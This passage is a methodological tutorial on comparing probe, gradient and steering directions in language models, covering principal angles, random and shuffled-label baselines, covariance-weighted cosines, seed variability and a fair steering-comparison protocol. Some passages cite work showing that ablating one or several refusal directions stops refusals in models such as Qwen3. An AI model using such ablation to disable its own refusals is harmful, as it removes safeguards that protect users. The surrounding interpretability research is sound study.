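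If we had only scaled (5, 3, 4) to length one, the largest singular value would have been 1.25, which is too large to be a cosine. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) orthonormalise their regression weights in *Transformers learn factored representations* because the score would otherwise depend on the arbitrary scaling and skew of the coefficients as well as on alignment. Comparing basis vectors pair by pair is also misleading. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, yet every cosine between the two bases has an absolute value of about 0.71.

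### What the summary scores hide

Papers usually condense the angles into one number. Emneby and colleagues give the largest angle, Fadnavis and colleagues the mean angle, and Shai and colleagues the mean squared cosine. Each summary treats some very different pairs of planes as equal:

| Principal angles | Largest angle | Mean angle | Mean squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 53.1° | 53.1° | 26.6° | 0.68 |
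| 0° and 90° | 90° | 45° | 0.50 |
| 45° and 45° | 45° | 45° | 0.50 |
| 90° and 90° | 90° | 90° | 0 |

The planes in the second row share a direction and those in the third row do not, but both averages are the same. The largest angle is the same in the second and fourth rows, even though the planes in the fourth have nothing in common. The smallest angle, however, shrinks by chance as the rank grows. In 768 dimensions, the smallest angle between two random subspaces of rank 64 is typically only about 57°. For small ranks, it is easy to list all the angles.

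Unlike the other summaries, the sum of the squared cosines can be used to bound how much an ablation changes an output. Fadnavis and colleagues consider an output that depends only on the activation's component in one subspace and changes by at most L per unit of movement there. If activations have the same variance σ² in every direction, the mean squared change in the output from ablating a second subspace is at most L²σ² times the sum of the squared cosines. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a small overlap along a high-variance direction can matter more than this bound suggests.

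### Subspaces of different rank

A probe often gives one direction, while an intervention search gives several. For subspaces of ranks k and m, UᵀV is a k × m matrix, and the number of angles equals the smaller rank. Shai and colleagues divide the sum of the squared cosines by this number. The resulting score is 1 when the larger subspace contains the smaller one and 0 when the two are orthogonal.

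For a single direction u, this score is the share of its squared length that lies in the larger subspace. For example, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has 36% of its squared length in the plane of the first two coordinates. A direction with a score of 1 would lie entirely in the plane but still cover only one of the plane's two dimensions.

High overlap scores are also more likely when the larger subspace has many dimensions. Noroozi and colleagues' "live" subspace covers two thirds of the dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, so a random direction has, on average, two thirds of its squared length in that subspace and lies about 35° from it. An angle of 35° to this subspace is therefore not evidence of alignment, although it would be remarkable between two single directions.

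Including unimportant dimensions can also change the measured overlap. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences generated by five independent hidden processes, each of which needs two dimensions. They varied one process at a time and took the principal components of the resulting activations as that process's subspace. During training, the subspaces became much closer to orthogonal, but only in their first two components. Later components carried little variance, so including them in the comparison would have made the subspaces look less separate.

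### The overlap expected by chance

The sum of the squared cosines equals the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, so its average for random subspaces is easy to derive. If we rotate the space so that the columns of U lie along the first k coordinate axes, the entries of UᵀV are the first k coordinates of each of the m vectors in V. Each vector has length 1, so the squares of its d coordinates sum to 1. If every orientation of V is equally likely, each square averages 1/d by symmetry. UᵀV has km entries, so the squared cosines sum to km/d on average. Only one of the two subspaces has to be random.

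Gemma 2 2B has d = 2,304, so two random directions have a mean squared cosine of 1/2,304, and a typical cosine is 1/48, or about 0.02. For two random planes, the squared cosines of the two principal angles sum to 4/2,304 on average. Their average is therefore 1/1,152, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.029 and an angle of 88.3°. Fadnavis and colleagues give this as the expected mean angle, but it is the angle whose squared cosine equals the average. The mean angle is slightly larger, about 88.6°.

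Angles are a poor scale for judging small overlaps because random directions in high-dimensional space are already close to 90° apart. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to 84.3°, which looks almost orthogonal, but in 2,304 dimensions it is nearly five times the typical cosine between two random directions. It is also large enough to matter in practice, because a small step along a direction that has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient changes the output a tenth as much as an equally long step along the gradient.

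When both ranks are high, the random baseline has very little spread. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the subspaces that attention heads in GPT-2 Small read from and write to, which have rank 64 in 768 dimensions. For random subspaces of this size, the squared cosines sum to an average of 5.33 out of a possible 64, and their formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.11, so almost any departure from uniform randomness looks significant. Even the kind of pairing closest to random had a noticeably different spread from the formula's. They advise caution with significance tests against this baseline and recommend building a baseline from the observed weights instead.

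### Fairer baselines

Trained directions are not uniformly random even when they carry no information about the property, partly because activations vary mostly along a few directions. Fadnavis and colleagues computed an average activation for each of the 365 days of the year in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. The covariance of these averages had a participation ratio of 11.5, in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

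If two vectors are drawn independently with covariance Σ, their squared dot product averages tr(Σ²) and the squared length of each averages tr(Σ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A typical cosine is therefore about √tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ), which is 1 divided by the square root of the participation ratio. With a ratio of 11.5, this gives 0.29, about 14 times the value for uniformly random directions. A cosine of 0.2 between a mean difference and a steering vector would be ten times the uniform baseline but still below the 0.29 typical of two unrelated vectors with this covariance.

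A more general baseline is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. Shuffled labels have no real relation to the activations, so the measured covariance c between the activation and the label is pure noise. This noise is larger along directions where activations vary more, and its own covariance is proportional to Σ. The consequences depend on the fitting method:

- The mean difference is a multiple of c, so with shuffled labels it behaves like a vector drawn with the activations' covariance.
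- The least-squares weight vector is Σ⁻¹c, which has a covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹, so it favours directions along which activations hardly vary.

With two coordinates of variance 100 and 0.01, the first vector usually lies within a few degrees of the first axis, and the second vector is usually that close to the second axis. If the model is sensitive along the first axis, a mean difference will overlap almost completely with the sensitive direction, even if the labels don't correspond to any property. A baseline of probes refitted to shuffled labels would reveal this, unlike a baseline of uniformly random directions, because the refitted probes have the same biases from the data and the method.

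This baseline involves shuffling the labels perhaps a thousand times and training a probe on each shuffle, with the activations, sensitive subspace, regularisation and rank held fixed. The result to report is the share of these probes that overlap with the sensitive subspace at least as much as the real probe does. Examples that share a sentence should keep a common label, because otherwise the shuffled data are more varied than the real data.

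An overlap above this baseline could still come from a correlated property. For example, a probe for service sentiment may also pick up food sentiment. Comparing with probes for other real properties of the same texts is a stricter test. The true directions may be related even if the overlap is no higher than the baseline, because noise in either estimate lowers the overlap.

### Functions and displacements

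Probe weight vectors and gradients define linear functions of the activation, while steering vectors, mean differences and activation patterns are displacements from one activation to another. An earlier example showed that changing the units affects a probe's weights and its activation pattern in opposite ways.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule for describing the same activations in new coordinates, h′ = Ah, where A is any invertible matrix. A displacement v becomes Av. A weight vector w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, because this keeps every score the same. The product w·v, the change in the score when the activation moves by v, is also the same in both descriptions, but the cosine between w and v can change.

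For example, w = (1, 1) and v = (1, 1) have a cosine of 1. If we express the first coordinate in units a tenth as large, v becomes (10, 1) and w becomes (0.1, 1). Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine falls to 0.20.

Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can turn functions into displacements consistently under all such changes without first choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Steering along a probe's weight vector implicitly relies on such a choice, because the vector gives the direction of the shortest step that raises the score by one, and which step is shortest depends on the units. Ablation relies on the same choice, since h − (u·h)u uses u both as a function, to measure a component, and as a displacement, to remove it.

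Yao and colleagues cite, as an example, work by Arditi and colleagues on how language models refuse requests. Arditi's team added a mean difference to activations in one experiment and projected out its normalised version in another, then presented both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but point out that the vector serves as a different mathematical object in each.

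In some parts of a model, the ordinary inner product is an arbitrary choice. Attention heads compare tokens through dot products between vectors called queries and keys. In standard dot-product attention, multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves these products, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. The cosine between two directions in query space can therefore differ between models that compute the same function. Position encodings that rotate queries and keys reduce the freedom to choose this matrix but don't remove it.

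This transformation does not affect the residual stream, however. The stream's normalisation layers also divide by the activation's ordinary length, or something close to it, which is a reason to prefer ordinary geometry there, but not a reason to think that ordinary angles track meaning.

Researchers often change coordinates without intending to, by standardising activations before they train a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares safety probes between models, each of which has its own standard deviations. To compare two probes' weights, it first converts each probe into one that gives the same scores on raw activations, by dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation. For its main comparison between models, it scales both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. A few coordinates with very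 large values dominated the cosines in raw coordinates, which ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across splits of the data for one model, so the paper does not interpret them.

### The causal inner product

If training doesn't determine an inner product, one can try to choose it by its consequences. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) does this for the last step of a language model. In that step, the context has a vector λ, each word y in the vocabulary has a vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Replacing every γ by Aγ and every λ by A⁻ᵀλ leaves all probabilities unchanged, so training cannot determine which of these sets of coordinates to use.

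A concept can be represented by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". The difference between the two word vectors works like a probe, because its inner product with the context vector λ gives the log-odds of one word against the other. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Male/female and English/French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English/French and English/Russian are not.

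A causal inner product is one that makes all causally separable concepts orthogonal. Park and colleagues prove that, if there are enough such concepts to span the space, this inner product converts each concept's probe direction into its steering vector. Adding that vector to λ makes the target concept more likely and leaves the probabilities of separable concepts unchanged.

To find the inner product, they add an assumption. For a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts should be uncorrelated, so that learning that a word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the choice to a family with d free parameters, and they have no principle for choosing among its members. They take the simplest,

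⟨γ₁, γ₂⟩ = γ₁ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ₂,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The steering vector for a concept with probe direction γ₁ is then Cov(γ)⁻¹γ₁.

They tested this on 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B. Adding the male-to-female steering vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but not of the capitalised "King" against "king". A large enough multiple of the vector made "queen" the most likely next word after "Long live the" and pushed "king" out of the top five. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, but this is weak evidence because almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal in 4,096 dimensions. Related concepts, such as pairs of languages, were not orthogonal, which is more informative.

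Park and colleagues' argument covers only the last step, where the output is a known function of λ·γ. They leave intermediate layers, which most probes read, to future work. Two conversions from earlier sections do work at those layers. Multiplying a probe's weights by Σ gives the activation pattern, and multiplying a gradient by G⁺ gives Wang and colleagues' steering step. The Fisher discriminant that Sadeghi and Becker use instead converts a displacement into a probe. For invertible matrices, all of these conversions give consistent results under a change of coordinates, but they can still disagree with one another because each defines the size of a step differently.

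### Weighting the overlap by the covariance

To compare a probe with a gradient, one can avoid choosing units by asking how similarly the two functions behave on real activations. The correlation between the scores w·h and g·h is

wᵀΣg / √(wᵀΣw · gᵀΣg).

This is a cosine in which Σ defines the inner product, and it does not depend on the coordinates.

The correlation between the scores w·x and g·x, where x is an activation, can have the opposite sign to the ordinary cosine between w and g. Suppose the two coordinates of x are uncorrelated and have variances 100 and 0.01, the probe is w = (0.1, 1), and the gradient is g = (0.1, −1). The ordinary cosine is (0.01 − 1)/1.01 = −0.98, so the vectors point in almost opposite directions. The covariance of the scores is 0.01 × 100 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.99, and each score has variance 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, so their correlation is 0.99/1.01 = +0.98.

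Both numbers are right. On ordinary inputs, the first coordinate moves each score by about 1 and the second by about 0.1, so the probe predicts the output very well. But a step of length one along w is almost entirely in the second coordinate, so it raises the probe's score by about 1 and lowers the output by about 1. Steering along the activation pattern, which is proportional to (10, 0.01), raises both.

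Low cosines between probes are therefore weak evidence that the probes detect different things. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains five kinds of probe for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, and interprets cosines well below 1 as "genuinely different directions". The weight vectors differ, but two of the probes could still give nearly the same score to every text.

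Displacements need the inverse of Σ, and comparing a function with a displacement needs both:

| Vectors compared | Covariance-weighted cosine |
|---|---|
| Two functions, w and g | wᵀΣg / √(wᵀΣw · gᵀΣg) |
| Two displacements, v and s | vᵀΣ⁻¹s / √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v · sᵀΣ⁻¹s) |
| A function w and a displacement v | w·v / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣ⁻¹v) |

To check whether unequal variances had distorted their angles, Fadnavis and colleagues multiplied the probe, DAS and random bases by Σ^(−1/2). This is correct for displacements, but probe weights need Σ^(1/2). In the example above, multiplying w and g by Σ^(−1/2) would give a cosine of almost exactly −1, even further from the correlation of their scores. They also estimated Σ from only 365 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, so in most directions it consists of the small constant they added to make it invertible.

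The third row of the table always gives 1 for a least-squares probe and the mean difference of the same data, because the probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ. A value of 1 is therefore not evidence that steering with the two vectors would have the same effect.

To compare subspaces of functions, one computes the scores of n activations along each of the k probe vectors and each of the m gradient vectors. The two sets of centred scores span two subspaces of an n-dimensional space. The cosines of the principal angles between these subspaces are the canonical correlations, which are the highest correlations possible between combinations of one set of scores and combinations of the other.

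Correlations also need their own baseline. Two uniformly random weight vectors in Gemma 2 2B have a typical cosine of 0.02, but when the participation ratio is 11.5, their scores typically have a correlation of about 0.29 in magnitude, because both sets of scores depend heavily on the same few high-variance directions. Refitting probes on shuffled labels also gives a suitable baseline, provided one recomputes the correlation for each refitted probe.

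The ordinary cosine and the correlation are best reported together, each with its baseline. The correlation measures how well the probe tracks the model's linearised output on the sampled inputs. The cosine shows how the output would respond to a step along the probe's weights, which is what matters for steering with them. If the correlation is high and the cosine is low or negative, the two vectors differ mainly along directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary.

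## Why directions differ between seeds

When a researcher repeats an analysis with a different seed, the direction it returns usually changes. The probe direction and the sensitive direction are therefore both estimates, and their overlap can be low just because one of them is unreliable. The seed may determine the sample of examples, the starting weights of the probe, the starting point of an intervention search or the training of the model itself. More data reduces only some of the resulting differences.

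### Sampling of examples

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how the choice of random examples affects a concept vector. To find a concept vector, a researcher typically contrasts a few dozen examples of the concept with N random examples from the training set. Each random draw gives a different vector. They measure this variability as the sum of the variances of the vector's coordinates. For vectors of length one, the sum equals 1 minus the average cosine between vectors from two independent draws.

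If the concept examples stay fixed and the number of random examples, N, is large, the variability of a logistic probe with a penalty on squared weights provably falls in proportion to 1/N. The main assumption is that the probe's vector converges to a limit as N grows. The random examples must also surround the average concept activation on all sides, and very large activations must be rare. For the mean difference, the result follows directly because the average of N independent activations has 1/N the variance of a single activation.

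They computed 50 vectors at each of several values of N between 10 and 300, and repeated this ten times. They used models for images, tables, text, and images with text, and fitted the curve a/N + b to many of the results. The table shows the fits for one middle layer of ResNet50 and the variability they imply at both ends of the range.

| Method | Fitted variability | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
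| Mean difference | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic probe | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

If variability fell in proportion to 1/N, it would drop by a factor of 30. The mean difference comes close to that, but the support vector machine's variability falls by little more than a third. The support vector machine's training procedure is also random, which may explain why its variability doesn't fall further. More examples reduce sampling noise, and Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the mean difference with as large an N as possible.

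Using more random examples doesn't remove the dependence on the concept examples, because the limit in the theorem is the best vector for those particular concept examples. In further experiments, using more concept examples also made the vectors more stable.

TCAV scores behave differently because they depend only on the sign of the product between the gradient and the concept vector. The variance of each product falls as 1/N, but the variance of the score often levels off, because a product that is zero in the limit has a random sign however small the noise becomes. With logistic probes in the ResNet50 layer above, the variance levelled off at about 0.001, a standard deviation of 0.04. With support vector machines as probes in one layer of a network that predicts income, it levelled off at about 0.07, a standard deviation of 0.27 for a score that ranges from 0 to 1.

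Averaging the scores of s independent runs divides their variance by s, so Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting a fixed number of random examples into several runs. But with fewer examples per run, the sign is less reliable for inputs whose product isn't zero, which pulls the average towards 0.5. Many small runs can therefore give a very reproducible score that understates the effect.

### Separable data and the optimiser

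When there are more dimensions than examples, a probe can vary between seeds even if the data stay the same, because many directions separate the examples perfectly. Without a penalty on the weights, the optimiser determines which one the probe finds.

The starting weights can also make the directions differ. The gradient of the logistic loss is a weighted sum of the training activations, so gradient descent never changes the part of w that is orthogonal to all of them. With 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the weights keep their random starting values along at least 3,996 dimensions. If this unchanged part is as long as the learned part, two probes trained on the same examples will have a cosine of only about 0.5. Starting from zero weights avoids this problem. Longer training also reduces it, but slowly, because the learned part grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

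Gradient descent tends towards the separating direction with the maximum margin, which makes the smallest score on the correct side as large as possible for a weight vector of a given length. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, tends towards a different solution, which maximises the smallest score when the size of the largest weight is fixed instead of the vector's length.

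Suppose singular subjects have the activation (3, 1) and plural ones (−3, −1). Among vectors of a given length, (3, 1) separates them best. If no weight may exceed 1, the best choice is (1, 1), which is 27° from (3, 1). In a high-dimensional space, the angle would be about 37° if the coordinates of the difference between the classes were normally distributed. A limit on the largest weight favours weights at plus or minus that limit. This fits what Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observed, that weights trained with Adam tended to form two clusters, while those trained with stochastic gradient descent on the same activations had a single peak.

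Knowing which optimiser was used isn't enough to determine the direction. Adam divides each step by an estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant ε, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that Adam behaves like gradient descent once the gradients are much smaller than ε, so it eventually approaches gradient descent's solution. Before that, it stays for a long time near the solution it would approach without ε. The number of steps needed to get a fixed distance towards the final solution grows as a power of 1/ε if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the steps, and exponentially if it shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

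These results assume that every step uses all the examples. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that with one example per step, the limit depends on the data set, and for some data sets it is the solution gradient descent reaches.

A penalty on the squared weights removes all of this variation, because the logistic loss then has exactly one minimum, which any optimiser will find if it runs to convergence. Wenkmann and Garreau's logistic probes had such a penalty, and the seed for their starting weights made almost no difference to the variability. The strength of the penalty still affects which direction the probe finds.

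### Weight vectors and patterns between folds

With a penalty and full convergence, the remaining differences between seeds come mostly from the data, and they are much larger for probe weights than for activation patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, recorded activations while LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reasoned step by step. They transplanted each activation into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and checked whether the answer was correct. They trained separate probes for each of 25 tasks and three layers to predict this outcome from the activation.

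They divided each task's questions into five folds and trained five probes, each on four of the folds. They then compared the two least similar of the five. The median cosine between the weight vectors was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, while for the activation patterns and the mean differences it was 0.99 in both models. One would expect this if the covariance in the pattern formula undoes the probe's amplification of sampling noise.

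The weights are probably even less stable than 0.82 suggests, because any two of the probes share three quarters of their training questions. Suppose the noise in a vector is the average of independent contributions from its four folds, and let σ² be the squared length of the noise divided by that of the noise-free vector. The cosine between two of the probes is then about

(1 + 0.75σ²) / (1 + σ²),

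which stays above 0.75 even if the vectors are almost pure noise. A cosine of 0.82 corresponds to σ² = 2.6. Two probes with no questions in common would then have a cosine of 1/(1 + σ²), or about 0.28. The same calculation turns 0.99 into 0.96. It is rough, since probe weights are not simple averages and Mehrafarin and Konstas also chose the strength of the penalty separately for each fold. But it does show how much shared data can flatter an unstable direction.

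A direction that is stable across seeds may still be wrong. If a probe for service sentiment has also learned food sentiment because the two are correlated in its training reviews, collecting more such reviews only makes the mixed direction more reproducible.

### Correcting an overlap for noise

Noise in either method's direction lowers the overlap between the two directions, and the agreement between seeds shows by how much. Let u and v be the unit vectors that the two methods would return with unlimited data, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. With limited data, the methods return u + e and v + f, where e and f are zero-mean noise.

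If e and f are independent, the dot product of the two estimates is still ρ on average. But the noise makes the estimates longer. In a space with many dimensions, e is nearly orthogonal to u, so the squared length of u + e is about 1 + σ₁², where σ₁² is the squared length of e. For v + f it is about 1 + σ₂². The expected cosine between the estimates is therefore about

ρ / √((1 + σ₁²)(1 + σ₂²)).

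Two independent runs of the first method share u but not the noise, so the cosine between them is r₁ = 1/(1 + σ₁²). For the second method it is r₂ = 1/(1 + σ₂²). Substituting these gives

observed cosine ≈ ρ √(r₁r₂).

Suppose a probe direction and a sensitive direction have an average cosine of 0.40, two runs of the probe have a cosine of 0.50, and two runs of the gradient method have a cosine of 0.80. The estimate of the true cosine is 0.40/√(0.50 × 0.80), or about 0.63. Correcting for noise therefore reduces the angle from 66° to 51°, so most of the disagreement remains.

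Averaging k independent runs also reduces the squared noise to 1/k of that in a single run, so with r₁ = 0.50, the average of ten probes would have a cosine of 0.91 with the average of another ten.

The correction fails if the runs are not independent:

- If the runs of one method share examples, r is too high and the correction is too small. The five folds above are an example. So are Wenkmann and Garreau's vectors, which share their concept examples.
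- If the two methods use the same examples, e and f may point partly the same way. This raises the observed cosine, and the corrected value can even exceed 1.

The safest design runs each method on its own separate parts of the data. If r₁ or r₂ is close to zero, the formula divides by a small and uncertain number, and the only real solution is more data. The formula also assumes that all differences between seeds are random scatter around one true direction, but the sources of variation below violate that assumption.

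### Different directions with the same effect

Several directions can have the same effect on the output, in which case no amount of data will single one out. If m = h₁ + h₂, adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) to the activation raises m by 1, although the two vectors are orthogonal. A model that stores the same information in two places may respond to either copy.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) extends this to the whole output. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of all logits with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, steering with v + v₀ changes every logit by the same amount as steering with v, to first order. Since v₀ can be arbitrarily long, the cosine between v and v + v₀ can be close to zero.

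The argument is sound for one prompt, but for many prompts the same v₀ must satisfy Jv₀ = 0 on all of them, and J changes with the prompt. Shafran and Geva found that sensitive directions differ between contexts, which suggests that fewer directions have no effect in any context than have no effect in a given context.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Each vector v was a mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts. They added random vectors orthogonal to v and used classifiers to score the generated text for the trait. Scores with and without the addition differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged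 from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the logits directly and found that adding an orthogonal vector as long as v moved them 54% to 84% as far as steering did in Llama, and 85% to 105% as far in Qwen. The added vectors therefore did affect the output, but the classifiers did not detect it. Similar scores from two nearly opposite vectors could also mean that neither changed the trait much.

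Their estimate of how many directions have no effect is also unreliable, because it counts directions along which activations hardly vary. A model can be very sensitive to such directions, such as the third coordinate in the first section's invented network. The algebra shows that steering vectors need not be unique, but the experiments don't measure how far from unique they are.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) similarly found geometrically distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance. But steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

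The symptom of this kind of variation is a low cosine between directions whose measured effects agree. The remedy is to compare the effects in more detail, using the matrix G, which describes how a small step changes the whole next-word distribution. For two steering vectors v and s, the weighted cosine

vᵀGs / √(vᵀGv · sᵀGs),

with G averaged over many contexts, ignores any component that never affects the prediction. If it is close to 1, the vectors differ mainly in ways that don't matter to the output. If it is low although a classifier gives both the same score, they probably have different side effects.

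### Restarts of an intervention search

A penalised logistic probe has a single best solution, but an intervention search may have many. Geiger and colleagues find the rotation for DAS by stochastic gradient descent, so the result can depend on the random starting rotation and the order of the training pairs. The loss depends on the rotation through all the later layers of the network, so it may have more than one minimum.

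Restarts can reach similar accuracy while finding different subspaces. One reason is that the chosen rank may be larger than the number of dimensions that carry the variable. For example, if two searches in a 4,096-dimensional space look for a subspace of rank 32, both might find the same two dimensions that carry the variable and fill the other 30 with random directions that have little effect. Two of the principal angles are then 0° and the other 30 lie between about 80° and 90°. The mean squared cosine is only 0.07, but listing all the angles shows that the subspaces share the two dimensions that carry the variable.

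Different directions can also have nearly the same loss. Once an interchange gives the expected verb with near certainty, a direction with a stronger effect barely lowers the loss, so searches from different seeds may settle on different adequate directions.

To find out what depends on the start, one can vary only the starting rotation while keeping the training pairs fixed, then do the reverse. If some directions recur in every run, an interchange along those alone shows whether they are sufficient. Lowering the rank until accuracy drops removes the arbitrary dimensions. If the subspaces work equally well but share no direction, the model may hold several copies of the variable, or some searches may have found a dormant route or a parasite feature. The checks for learned directions described earlier can help tell these cases apart. Averaging the subspaces or applying the noise correction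 would make them harder to distinguish.

### Unstable vectors inside a stable subspace

Sometimes individual vectors change with the seed while the subspace containing them stays the same. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in sparse autoencoders in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without labels and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them.

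Researchers trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and used 64 at a time. The researchers counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training on up to 10 billion tokens reduced the share of these rarely reappearing features only to about 8%.

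The unstable features affected the model's predictions less than the stable ones did. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of features from the reconstructed activations and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. Removing unstable features harmed its predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the spaces that the unstable features span. The main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for its own. They conclude that the runs often produce different vectors within a shared region.

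An artificial example shows how autoencoders trained with different seeds can learn different directions. Its activations had 32 dimensions and were built from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many sets of vectors can describe the same plane, and the seed determines which set the autoencoder learns.

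The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The unstable features have an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500, which is 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions. A random subspace that large already contains about 60% of any vector's squared length, so good agreement between runs is less surprising than it would be for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that this mechanism causes every unstable feature.

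Comparing subspaces instead of single vectors is the remedy when a property needs more than one dimension. But disagreement between seeds is not by itself evidence that a property has several dimensions. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, a blog post, initially listed this disagreement as evidence that refusal has several dimensions, because refusal probes with different seeds had lower cosines than expected. When a reader asked why the seeds diverged, the author attributed it largely to the data, which consisted of about 120 examples, mostly about cybersecurity.

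The post has better evidence that refusal involves several dimensions. In larger Qwen3 models, ablating one direction was not enough to stop refusals, but ablating several was. The post also reports cosines of around 0.3 between the mean differences for separate topics. These mean differences came from 1,271 harmful prompts in 74 topics, or about 17 per topic, so noise may have lowered the cosines. If the mean differences from two independent samples of about 17 prompts on the same topic also had a cosine of only 0.3, correcting for noise would put the true cosine between topics near 1.

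A held-out test can distinguish noise from variation within a shared subspace. Researchers can train probes with many seeds on separate samples, subtract the average probe vector from each, and build a subspace from half of the resulting vectors. If the seeds vary within a small shared subspace, the subspace built from the first half will contain most of the squared length of the other half. If they differ because of noise along many dimensions, most of that squared length will fall outside it. Noise concentrated in a few high-variance directions would look like a shared subspace, so the same calculation with shuffled labels should serve as the baseline.

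### Separately trained models

When the models themselves are trained from different seeds, their directions don't share a coordinate system. Venkatesh and Kurapath explain that an invertible change of coordinates in one layer, undone by the next layer's weights, changes the steering vectors but not the network's function. The simplest case is two networks with the same neurons in a different order. If neuron 5 in one has the same function as neuron 812 in the other, the directions along those neurons have a cosine of zero even though they play the same role.

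In a transformer's residual stream, the change would have to apply to every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, and the normalisation layers restrict it roughly to rotations. Rotations are enough to give the cosine any value. Before comparing directions, one therefore has to align the models:

1. Run both models on the same texts and collect the activations at corresponding layers and positions.
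2. Subtract each model's average activation.
3. Find the orthogonal matrix Q that brings Qh from the first model as close as possible to h from the second, in the sense of least squares. A singular value decomposition of the covariance between the two sets of activations gives the solution.
4. Check the fit on new texts, then compare Qw from the first model with the probe weights w from the second.

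In 4,096 dimensions, Q has about 8.4 million free parameters. If there are fewer activations than dimensions, part of Q is arbitrary, so fitting Q takes many more texts than training a probe. These texts should also be different from the ones used to train the probes, because otherwise the alignment could match the probes' noise too.

Researchers can also align models by function. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) describes how DAS rotates activations so that each causal variable has its own block of coordinates. With such a rotation for each of two models, a researcher could transplant a block from one model into the other and see whether the output changes as intended.

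However, one can compare a probe's direction with a direction the model is sensitive to without aligning the models. One can measure the overlap inside each model and treat the results as a sample, with one value per training run. Training a probe with a hundred seeds on a single model gives a precise estimate of the overlap for that model, but it doesn't show how much the overlap would change if someone trained the model again.

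## Testing whether the best detector is the best steering direction

The angle between a probe's direction and a steering direction doesn't show how well the probe's direction would steer or how well the steering direction would detect. To find out which steers better, researchers have to steer with both and compare the results. This comparison is easy to get wrong, because one direction may appear to steer better only because it disturbs the model more.

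### A fair comparison

1. Fix the layer and the token position. Fit every direction on the same kind of text that the model will process during steering.
2. Choose a measure of the intended effect, such as the log-odds of positive against negative words. Also collect neutral texts that have nothing to do with the property.
3. Steer along each direction at several strengths. At each strength, record the intended effect and the side effect, which is the average KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities on the neutral texts with and without steering.
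4. Compare the intended effects at the same side effect. For small steps, the divergence grows with the square of the strength, so one interpolates in its square root.
5. Repeat this with random directions and with probes trained on shuffled labels.
6. Choose the best direction, layer or strength on one part of the data and report its effect on another.
7. Read some of the output, because an automatic measure may count broken text as a success.

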